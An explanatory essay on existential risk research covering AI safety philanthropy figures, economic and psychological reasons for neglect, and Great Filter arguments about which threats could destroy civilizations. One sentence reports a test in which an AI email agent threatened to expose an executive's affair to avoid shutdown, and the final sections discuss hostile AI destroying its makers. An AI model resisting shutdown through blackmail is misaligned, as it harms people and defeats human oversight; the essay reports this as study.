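In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord wrote that the body responsible for upholding the ban on biological weapons had a budget of $1.4 million a year, less than the average McDonald's restaurant, and that the world spent more on ice cream than on making sure that new technologies would not destroy it. Both comparisons predate a very large increase in private giving, most of it for AI.

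The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. Not all of this is for research, since fieldbuilding means training and recruiting people. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to a new AI alignment research organization called Resolution, was nearly as large as everything it gave to AI safety in 2024. Its giving for biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million by September 2026.

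Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, tries to list the other philanthropic funders. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a recruitment page, since removed |
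| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its own upper limit, which includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Plan stated in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations already made |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for a first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
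| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mostly projections from partial figures |

These add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but the totals include some money twice. Coefficient Giving supports one of the smaller funders, BlueDot Impact, which also makes grants. Moskovitz also put $29 million directly into this year's main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose other backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to matter much, and that looks right, because the 2026 total would still be $1.65 billion even if every funder below Astralis in the table only passed on money already counted above it.

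The uncertainty of the estimates is a bigger worry. The four funders after Coefficient Giving account for $650 million, over a third of the total, and all of that is based on plans and guesses. In August an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's giving for 2026 at $350 million, and by November the estimate was $200 million. Even the figures for 2025 differ. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient Giving includes $85 million from a separate fund for global catastrophic risks, while Coefficient Giving's own figure for AI is $351 million.

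The table leaves out government spending and the AI companies' own budgets. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history published on the forum LessWrong, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. Philanthropy has grown so much since then that it may be ahead again. The companies employ many safety researchers but don't generally publish what they spend on them, so there is no reliable figure for total spending on AI safety research.

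### How much that is for a problem of this size

Shulman and Thornley's programme of precautions, described in the previous section, would cost up to $40 billion a year, more than twenty times the $1.85 billion. Charles Jones's simple calculation, from the same section, suggested spending 1.8 percent of GDP for AI alone. For the United States, with a GDP of roughly $30 trillion, that is $540 billion a year, or about 290 times the $1.85 billion.

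Neither comparison is like for like. Shulman and Thornley would spend most of their money on protection, while a good part of the $1.85 billion goes to research and training. Counting government and company spending would narrow the gap. Both estimates also depend on guesses about how much the spending would achieve. But even if Jones's figure were cut to a hundredth, present giving would still fall short.

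A more popular comparison is with spending on AI itself. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres and their chips. That is over 500 times the philanthropic total for AI safety that year, but the two sums needn't be equal, just as a country needn't spend as much on inspecting bridges as on building them. It is more useful to compare how fast they are growing, because if each new generation of AI systems brings new dangers, a safety budget has to grow just to keep up. Coefficient Giving's AI grants have grown sixfold in two years, faster than the industry's investment, so on this rough measure AI safety is less neglected relative to the industry than it was in 2024.

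### Is AI safety now well funded?

Some critics think there is already far too much money. In November 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, argued that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the technology industry's culture. She has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a moratorium, and traces much of their money to a few donors from effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (later convicted of fraud). She puts the amount at more than $1 billion.

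That total combines many years of giving to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. It mixes laboratory research with lobbying, so it can't show how much anyone spends on research. It can show that a small group of people pays for much of the field, and Coefficient Giving's share of the table above supports this.

A second critical tally is much higher. The Bull Moose Project, an American political group, says that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s account of the group's report deceptive. The $5.9 billion can't all have gone to AI safety. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion in its history, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and it is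 a major funder of global health and animal welfare. The Bull Moose Project's report also puts combined donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations at $611 million. Manifund's database of AI safety grants had reached $3.5 billion by November 2026, from more than 800 funders, with entries going back to 2007. Of the cumulative figures, this is the closest to what the critics are trying to measure.

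The funders mostly reply that money no longer holds the work back. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is its own staff's time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive in a field with too few organizations to use it.

If so, an extra dollar for AI safety buys less than it did a few years ago, and an extra capable person is worth more. On the rule of thumb that each doubling of spending brings equal progress, a sixfold rise cuts the value of the next dollar to a sixth. The rule assumes that the problem stays the same, but Coefficient Giving is hurrying because it thinks the problem is changing. It believes that AI powerful enough to transform society may be only a few years away, and that money is worth more now than in two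 years because organizations need time to hire and grow. A dollar might therefore buy less research than before and still be well spent, because less time remains to spend it.

Much more money may be coming. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that Anthropic and OpenAI going public would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10 percent of that each year, annual giving would be roughly $40 billion. Directing a twentieth of that giving to AI safety would double the philanthropic total for 2026.

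The field would then depend even more heavily on the industry it studies. TNW, a technology news site, observes that the money comes from the same handful of AI companies, whether through founders, employees or corporate budgets. A fall in those companies' value could cut research funding without making AI any safer. The donors' independence is also in question. Coefficient Giving says that by default it gives its shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it pays people to study. This arrangement covers its own investments, but the next wave of donors will still have made their money from AI companies.

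Jehn and colleagues summarize a 2023 paper by Thorstad, the critic of Bostrom's arithmetic, as finding that the cost-effectiveness of reducing existential risk depends strongly on the assumptions but is probably good because humanity invests so little in it. Growth since then has weakened this argument for giving to AI safety.

### General research, nuclear war and threats not yet conceived

Very little of the new money goes to the study of existential risk in general. In 2023 the Cambridge centre announced a new director, Matthew Connelly, and said a $1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had made the appointment possible. That grant paid for one five-year post, and Resolution's would have paid for 160. By May 2026 the centre had another new director, S. M. Amadae.

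Two funds with a wider remit have also shut. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. It gave $5 or $6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. About $3.7 million remained, so lack of money doesn't seem to have been the cause. In *Closing the LTFF*, the managers explain that they had decided to step back and that donors had trusted them in particular to use the money as intended. They also complained of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. EA Funds has replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which for now will support work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI.

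The other closure is Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to the public and covered catastrophic risks from new technology. It raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. Because of both closures, Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, has to change its recommendations. It explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't carry over its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to a successor with a new team and a different scope. Someone with $500 to give to catastrophic risk in general has fewer options than a year ago, although this is otherwise the field's best year for funding.

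There seems to be no current total for philanthropic spending on nuclear risk. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, had four grantmakers for nuclear risk and six for AI at the start of 2026. It also helped launch a $10 million consortium to "revitalize the field of nuclear philanthropy", which suggests the field was weak. The $10 million is about 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

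That doesn't make nuclear war a neglected subject overall. Governments have worked on arms control for decades, and these figures don't include their spending. Jehn and colleagues cite a study in which nuclear war accounted for 69 percent of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library. The new donors have mostly not funded work on it, unsurprisingly, since much of their wealth comes from technology companies and many of them expect AI to be the greater danger. A researcher working on nuclear winter may still find it harder to get a grant than one working on AI safety, though nobody has published figures to settle it.

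There appears to be no figure for unconceived threats, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce one. A foundation can set up a programme on pandemics or AI, but there are no specialists to apply for grants on a threat that nobody has described. None of the ten clusters covers such threats, although Jehn and colleagues mention one search for overlooked risks, a 2024 horizon scan. Some of the existing money probably helps anyway. A plan to feed people without sunlight works whether the cause is a volcano, a nuclear war or something no one has foreseen, and some methods can detect a pathogen that no one has identified before. But these projects have to compete for money as food research or biosecurity, and a funder who judges them only by known dangers will undervalue them.

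## Why would a threat to everyone attract so little research?

Everyone has a reason to want research on a threat that endangers everyone, but economists have a standard explanation of why nobody may pay for it. Political scientists, psychologists and people who work on existential risk have offered other explanations, and the evidence for these varies greatly in quality.

### A good that nobody can sell

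A public good is something that people can enjoy without paying for it, and that doesn't run out as more people enjoy it. Clean air is a public good, and safety from extinction is a global one. Sebastian Farquhar and his co-authors argue in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) that a country bears the full cost of lowering the risk but gets only a small part of the benefit.

Suppose a country of 40 million people, one two-hundredth of the world's population, could spend $1 billion on research that would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Across eight billion people, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If each life is worth $1 million, the world would gain $8 billion. Only 40 of those lives, worth $40 million, would be in the country itself, so it would get back four cents for every dollar it spent. If 200 countries of this size shared the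 cost, each would pay $5 million for the same $40 million benefit, but each would gain even more by letting the other 199 pay.

Counting later generations makes the mismatch worse. If the research also protected ten future generations as large as this one, the total benefit would rise to $88 billion, and the share going to the country's present citizens would fall from 0.5 percent to less than 0.05 percent. Farquhar and his co-authors call this temporal free riding, because people alive now save money by leaving the risk to people who cannot yet vote.

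This explanation works less well for a large, rich country. At $10 million a life, the same research would be worth $3.3 billion to the 330 million people of the United States, so they should be willing to pay for it even if no other country contributes. The benefits to living Americans alone were also enough for Shulman and Thornley's programme of precautions to pass its test. If such estimates are roughly right, free riding is not the only reason the United States does so little. Countries also do not always free-ride. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came into force in 1989, only a few years after scientists discovered the damage. Nearly every state has ratified it, although it has no central enforcement body and many of its benefits will go to people not yet born.

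Private companies have even less reason to pay for existential risk research. An insurer loses money when the houses it covers burn, so it has a reason to support fire research and reward customers who fit smoke alarms. It can also work out a price, because a house has about a 1 in 300 chance of catching fire each year, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister. Leigh also points out that future people cannot buy insurance or sue for damages. Extinction would leave no policyholders, heirs or courts, so an insurer would never have to pay a claim for it. Even in a disaster with survivors, an insurer cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that point.

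Leigh adds that firms have strong reasons to develop powerful technology but weak ones to make it safe, because they can sell the technology, while much of the benefit of safety goes to rivals and future generations. A carmaker that fears lawsuits will look for faults in its brakes. But a fault that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue, so a company has no similar reason to look for one, apart from its owners' wish to stay alive.

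### Voters and disaster spending

Governments could act where markets fail, but politicians need votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They also compared each county with itself over time, so that its long-standing political leanings would not distort the findings.

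Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, but Healy and Malhotra estimate that increasing it by 1 percent, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following election cycle by $49.4 million, which is more than $7 for each dollar spent. After allowing for interest and the gradual decay of projects such as flood walls, they put the total return at about $15 per dollar. This is an average, and the next project would presumably return less. Nevertheless, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

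Voters ignored both large and small projects, even those that began and ended within one presidential term. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had never heard of the projects.

That now looks like a good part of the answer. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults. When asked to choose, 69 percent put prevention before relief and 20 percent put relief first. They also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Extra spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as extra spending on relief. Voters also approved nine of eleven actual referendums on disaster prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials are wrong if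 they assume that voters will punish them for such spending.

The two results are compatible because survey respondents learn what the governor spent, which most voters don't know. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, whose study is the subject of WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), also concluded that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they have never lived through a disaster. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention. If so, legislators may not bother to publicize prevention efforts.

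For a politician who wants credit, it makes little difference whether voters dislike prevention or never hear of it. Research on existential risk is also much harder to notice than a flood wall, because people can see the wall hold back a river every few years but will never see an extinction that a study prevented. Daniel Drezner, who teaches a course on the end of the world at the Fletcher School, thinks politicians can hardly ever claim credit for preventing a crisis, because voters rarely ask what would have happened otherwise. Still, applying findings about floods to extinction relies on analogy, and none of these surveys included questions about research.

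### How people judge extinction

Parfit predicted that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the first or second step was the greater loss. Parfit was right. Of the 213 British participants who reached this question in its plain form, only 50 (23 percent) chose the step from 80 percent to everyone.

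Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned other participants to different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth described that future as very long and extremely happy. The table gives the share who thought the final step, to extinction, was the greater loss. The samples were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 of the American public, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

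| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The American repeat confirmed most of the British results, though the effect of the sterility version was too small to rule out chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and tend not to think of the future unless someone brings it up. This can explain only part of the result, because half of the British participants and most of the Americans still held the majority view after the reminder, and some of them presumably disagree with Parfit.

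No one seems to have independently repeated this comparison. The closest follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026), shares an author with the first study. In it, 251 Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight public problems, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet in another sample, of 185 Americans, the median participant wanted the world to spend 11 percent of its income on preventing extinction. The median guess at what it already spends was 2 percent, or more than $2 trillion a year, which is far more than the actual amount.

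Insensitivity to scale might explain why a danger to everyone ranks below homelessness. In a 1992 experiment that the Global Priorities Project describes, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in ponds of oil, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, one group first said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the government's top priority. Their median threshold for extinction was then 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent among people who had not considered the city. Yet the two groups gave extinction about the same priority over healthcare, education and other problems. In a separate experiment, teaching people to calculate expected value did not change their priorities either. So people do neglect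 scale, but correcting this may not change their priorities much, perhaps because they feel they owe more to those already in need.

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Nobody can recall a human extinction, but people don't dismiss the possibility when asked about it. The median American in the study by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5 percent, close to the median of 6 percent in a survey of 80 specialists. The heuristic may have more influence on what people think about unprompted. Even recent examples don't always lead to action. SARS, MERS, Ebola and Zika all came before COVID-19, and Leigh recalls that many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020.

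### Academic careers

Researchers need to publish and get hired, and existential risk has usually been a poor subject for both. Universities hire by discipline, so a young scholar who combines volcanology, ethics and arms control may find that no department sees the work as its own. Ord told Times Higher Education that some academics might see such topics as "too big for the profession", and that it is easier to publish on a question thousands have already written about. He could spend years on *The Precipice* because the European Research Council and a private donor paid for his post. Leigh thinks economists in particular have avoided studying extinction because their methods suit small changes and risks with known odds.

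Feedback is also very slow. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether a forecast was right. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of human extinction at 1 in 1,000 per year and another puts it a hundred times lower, at 1 in 100,000. The chance that humanity survives the next forty years, about the length of a career, is 96 percent on the first estimate and 99.96 percent on the second. If it does survive, their colleagues will still have almost no evidence of which researcher was better at the job.

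The evidence that academics fear looking unserious is mostly anecdotal. Drezner takes the subject seriously enough to teach it, yet in a 2024 newsletter he described its remaining backers as "Really wealthy dudes who read a lot of bad science fiction". A doctoral student who read that might well pick another topic. One of his readers commented that people who do intellectual work for a living can't stray far from the consensus without being taken for crackpots. A survey of researchers who considered the field and stayed out would be much better evidence, but there doesn't seem to be one.

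### What the AI boom does to these explanations

The risk from AI has most of the features that are supposed to cause neglect. Protection from it is a global public good, an AI catastrophe might leave no one to claim damages, and nothing like it has ever happened. But people still worry about it. Americans distrust AI so much that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, has accused donors of manufacturing the distrust. Specialists are worried too. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Leigh, found a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, for the chance of human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of human power. Donations for AI safety have also multiplied within two years.

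Free riding evidently doesn't prevent all funding. A few very rich people can pay for a public good by themselves if they care enough about it, and Drezner argues that they have outsized influence on existential risk because so few other interest groups work on it. A handful of donors do pay most of the bill, which is what one would expect from the economists' argument if most people and governments leave it to others.

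The boom gives some support to the idea that people worry about what they can picture. Many now use AI at work, and they can read about tests like the one Leigh describes, in which Anthropic had a model act as a company's email agent. When an executive planned to shut it down, the model threatened to reveal his affair. But Open Philanthropy gave Bostrom's institute £13.3 million in 2018, years before most people had used a chatbot, so argument alone must have persuaded some donors. Worrying about a danger also doesn't make it a priority, since someone can be very concerned about AI and still want the government to fix healthcare first.

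AI has also removed several of the academic obstacles by giving researchers a home discipline, computer science, and systems on which they can get experimental results within days. None of this helps with a threat that nobody has described. Nobody can simulate it or poll the public about it, and no company will look for it to avoid a lawsuit. Anyone who wants money for a general search has to rely on abstract argument, which has persuaded a few donors but not the people Coleman and colleagues taught.

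### Was the neglect reasonable?

Perhaps researchers stayed away because there was little to find out. However great a danger is, studying it is useless if the research can't teach anyone anything. Nobody in 1850 could have done useful research on hydrogen bombs. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of success today and would have a 10 percent chance in twenty years, when scientists will have better tools. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance of one during the wait is only about 2 percent, so a funder who can pay for the project only once should wait.

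The history of asteroid research fits this view. Protection from asteroids is a global public good and mostly benefits future people, but astronomers had telescopes that could detect dangerous asteroids and used them to search. By 2017, according to the Global Priorities Project, they had found around 94 percent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across, and NASA believed they had found all those at least ten kilometres across. The growth of AI safety also fits, since much of the money arrived once there were capable systems to study. So does the complaint in *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* that the study of extinction had few reliable methods.

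Other cases don't fit this explanation. Farquhar and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that more detailed climate models of nuclear winter, and research on how survivors might cope, would bring high returns. Scientists had the tools for both. The government spent little on flood control even though, if Healy and Malhotra are right, its return was large and measurable.

The argument for waiting also assumes that better tools will arrive even if nobody works on the problem. If they won't, waiting only delays them. Farquhar and his co-authors conclude from the same lack of knowledge that research on a dangerous technology should begin early, because nobody can expect to have the right tools when it appears. This is more convincing for a technology people can already roughly foresee than for one nobody has imagined, where they would hardly know what tools to build. But some threats nobody has conceived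 of may already be possible, as nuclear winter probably was before anyone described it, so the excuse that nothing could be learned about them may be false.

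## What would a threat have to be like to destroy any advanced civilization?

Nobody can describe an unconceived threat, but we can work out some of the properties it would need to destroy virtually every advanced civilization. Most of this reasoning starts from the fact that astronomers have found no sign of any other civilization.

### The arithmetic of the Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson gave the puzzle its usual form in *The Great Filter* (1998), which lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly through space: the right star system, a molecule that can reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and expansion to other stars. No planet within sight seems to have completed them all, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls whatever makes it improbable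 the Great Filter.

Let N be the number of planets where life might begin, p the chance that such a planet reaches our stage, and q the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand visibly. The number of visible civilizations we should expect is then

N × p × q.

We see no other advanced civilizations. If the expected number were five, and each planet's fate were independent of the others, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 percent. So the expected number is probably around one or less.

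Since the observable universe has about 10^22 stars, p × q has to be extremely small. Hanson suggested that this might be because there are eleven hard steps, which consist of finding a suitable planet, nine biological steps, and avoiding self-destruction. In their recent review *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) calculate that if each step has a 1 percent chance, the chance of passing all eleven is 10^-22, or about one success in the observable universe.

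The silence limits only the product. If p is small enough, we may be the first to get this far, and no later catastrophe is needed to explain the empty sky. The next section considers whether the evidence favours a filter behind us or ahead of us. But suppose that a million civilizations have reached our stage and none has become visible. A disaster that destroys 99 percent of them leaves 10,000 survivors, so it cannot explain the silence. The table shows how the number of survivors depends on the initial number of civilizations.

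| Share that the disaster destroys | Survivors out of 100 | Survivors out of 10,000 | Survivors out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

Several disasters together could explain why we see no other civilizations. Three independent ones that each destroy 99 percent would reduce a million civilizations to one. If nuclear war destroyed 99 percent of civilizations, it would not explain the silence by itself, but our own chance of survival would still be only 1 in 100.

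All this assumes that survivors would become visible. Bostrom expects them to send out self-replicating probes, machines that land, mine raw materials and build copies of themselves. At 1 percent of the speed of light, such probes could reach every planet in the galaxy in about twenty million years, a short time compared with the billions of years that some planets have existed. Energy would not be much of an obstacle either. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at that speed carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. The launch would waste some energy, and slowing down on arrival would take more. Bostrom argues that one civilization sending out probes would be enough to fill the galaxy, even if most preferred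 to stay at home.

A filter need not be a catastrophe, though. Hanson allows that interstellar travel may be far harder than it looks, even for machines. Civilizations might then live for millions of years around their own suns and we would never notice them.

### Fatal, universal and permanent

Bostrom's favoured candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and hardly any survives. Both conditions would have to hold almost without exception. Even if 99.9 percent of a million civilizations discovered the technology and it destroyed 99.9 percent of those, 1,000 would never discover it and 999 would survive it, leaving nearly 2,000.

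The destruction also has to be permanent. Rome and the Maya cities fell, but Bostrom points out that a collapse lasting a few hundred or a few thousand years makes no difference on a cosmic timescale. A civilization that collapsed a thousand times and took 10,000 years to recover each time would lose ten million years, and some planets are billions of years older than ours. Repeated attempts at reaching the stars also improve the odds. If each attempt has a 99 percent chance of failure, a planet with a hundred independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

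In a later blog post, *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson thinks that even human extinction might only delay the rise of an advanced civilization, because the Earth can support life for about another 1.5 billion years. Brains have grown fairly steadily over the last half billion years, so if some animals or even simpler creatures survived, something as clever as humans would probably evolve again. An asteroid that wiped us out would not stop these successors, but a dangerous technology could, because they would live under the same laws of physics and might well make the same discovery.

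### Natural disasters

Bostrom expected some civilizations to escape natural disasters by luck, and for asteroid impacts we can estimate how many would. According to Wilman and colleagues, a body about ten kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits the Earth roughly every 100 million years. If a civilization needs a million years to spread to other stars, a generous allowance, it has about a 1 percent chance of being hit first. Of a million civilizations, some 990,000 would spread without facing such an impact, and the rest might be able to deflect it. The hazard also varies between planetary systems. In the simulations that Wilman and colleagues cite, a system forms an asteroid belt only if it has two giant planets in suitable places.

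Supervolcanoes fail for the same reason. They erupt at random, and planets presumably differ in how often they have them.

Gamma-ray bursts, narrow beams of radiation from certain dying stars, look like a better candidate because one burst can be lethal thousands of light years away and could set back life on many planets at once. But Wilman and colleagues put the present rate of catastrophic bursts and nearby supernovae at about one per billion years for a planet like ours, so the chance of one occurring within a million years is about 0.1 percent. Bursts were more frequent when the galaxy was young and may have delayed the appearance of complex life, which would make them part of a filter in our past.

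### War, warming and engineered disease

Nuclear physics is the same on every planet, so almost every advanced civilization could presumably build nuclear weapons. It is much harder to believe that they would all destroy themselves with them. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological ruin. Even that would explain only six of the 22 factors of ten.

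In *The Great Filter isn’t magic either*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI and existential risk, adds that each year without a nuclear war is evidence that such a war isn't virtually certain. But a moderate risk can still accumulate. If civilizations faced a 1 percent chance of a fatal war every year, 13 percent would survive 200 years, and about one in a million would survive 1,400. Those that settled other planets in that time might survive longer, since a war would have to reach every settlement to destroy them.

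Climate change has a similar weakness. *Great Filter*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that global warming could not kill 999,999,999 of every billion civilizations, because now and then one would reach space before it ruined its planet. Waste heat is a more universal version of the problem, because all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or fusion. Wilman and colleagues report that if human energy use keeps growing at 2.6 percent a year, this heat will itself begin to warm the planet by about 2250. No civilization can use energy without producing heat, but it can stop increasing its energy use. With a stable population and 75 gigajoules per person per year, enough for a good standard of living, solar panels on less than 10 percent of the land could supply everyone.

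Engineered disease comes closer to passing the test. John Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) adopts Bostrom's two conditions and models a civilization in which many people can make a pathogen capable of ending it. If a million people have that ability, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year, the civilization has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year. Half of such civilizations would be gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 would be left after 56,000 years.

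This is an impressive result from such a small risk per person, and unlike nuclear war it doesn't depend on what a few governments decide. But reducing a million civilizations to one takes 20 halvings, or about 14,000 years. The risk would have to stay as high as it was at the start for all that time, with no civilization developing good vaccines, restricting the equipment or founding a settlement that quarantine can protect. Each civilization has an even chance of surviving the first 700 years, during which it might do any of these. If a hundred million people had the ability, half the civilizations would be gone in seven years, and civilizations would have much less time to protect themselves, but it is less clear that every one would let the ability spread so widely.

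### Experiments and permanent regimes

Bostrom's list of existential risks also includes high-energy physics experiments. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 forum post by Gregory Lewis, suggests that physics might be "booby trapped", so that every technological civilization would eventually carry out some experiment that seems natural to try and unforeseeably wreck its planet. This candidate fits Bostrom's conditions better than any other, because the trap would be the same everywhere, curiosity would lead people into it, and a single mistake would be enough.

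However, the damage would have to be local. The Effective Altruism Forum entry cites Katja Grace, who observed in 2010 that a disaster that destroys space itself, or everyone in the observable universe at once, cannot be the filter because we are still here. If an experiment had set off an endlessly growing bubble of destruction long enough ago and near enough, it would have reached us. So the experiment would have to ruin a planet and any nearby settlements without the damage spreading further. Nobody has identified such an experiment, and the explanation fits well mainly because it is so unspecific.

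A permanent totalitarian regime would keep a civilization alive but prevent it from leaving its star system. Hanson separates disasters of "too little coordination", such as war, from disasters of "too much coordination", in which a world government stops anyone from settling other stars. Such a government might have a good reason to do this, because it could not control colonists many light years away, and in time they could become more powerful than it.

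For this to explain the silence, nearly every civilization would need such a government, and the government would have to last almost forever. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of falling each year would last a million years on average, which is still far too short. Hanson finds it hard to imagine a ban lasting long enough, but he also finds it hard to imagine the death of all life on Earth, and he worries about both disasters about equally.

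### An AI that outlives its makers

A hostile superintelligent AI seems a poor candidate for such a threat, even though every advanced civilization would probably try to build intelligent machines. If an AI destroyed its makers and then spread through space in search of materials and energy, we should be able to see the AI. Grace made this point in 2010, Hanson took it up the same year in *Beware Future Filters*, and Lewis argued it at greater length in his forum post and in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). If a million civilizations had each produced an expanding AI, those AIs would be as conspicuous as their makers' own colonies, and they would probably have killed us already.

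This does not make AI any safer for us. Intelligent life may be so rare that nobody else has built an AI, in which case we can't infer from the empty sky how an AI would treat its makers. Lewis's argument rules out the combination of many civilizations reaching our stage and most of them dying by creating an AI that expands. The economist James Miller (2018) concludes from this, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, that convincing evidence for both a filter ahead and a hostile AI might be better news than convincing evidence for only one, because humanity can be at risk from at most one of them.

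Some commenters on Lewis's post think an expanding AI could escape notice by travelling at nearly the speed of light. Probes crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years at 99.9 percent of that speed would arrive only about 100 years after the light from their departure, so hardly anyone would see them coming. Others reply that this would explain why we see no approaching AI, but not why none has arrived. Many planets are far older than ours, and if such AIs were common, one would probably have taken over the Earth long before humans evolved.

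An AI might also destroy its makers and then stay where it was because its goals required few resources. One commenter gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to stimulate its own reward signal. But nearly all hostile AIs would have to be like this. If one in a thousand had goals that required more material than its own solar system could supply, a million civilizations would still have produced a thousand expanding AIs.

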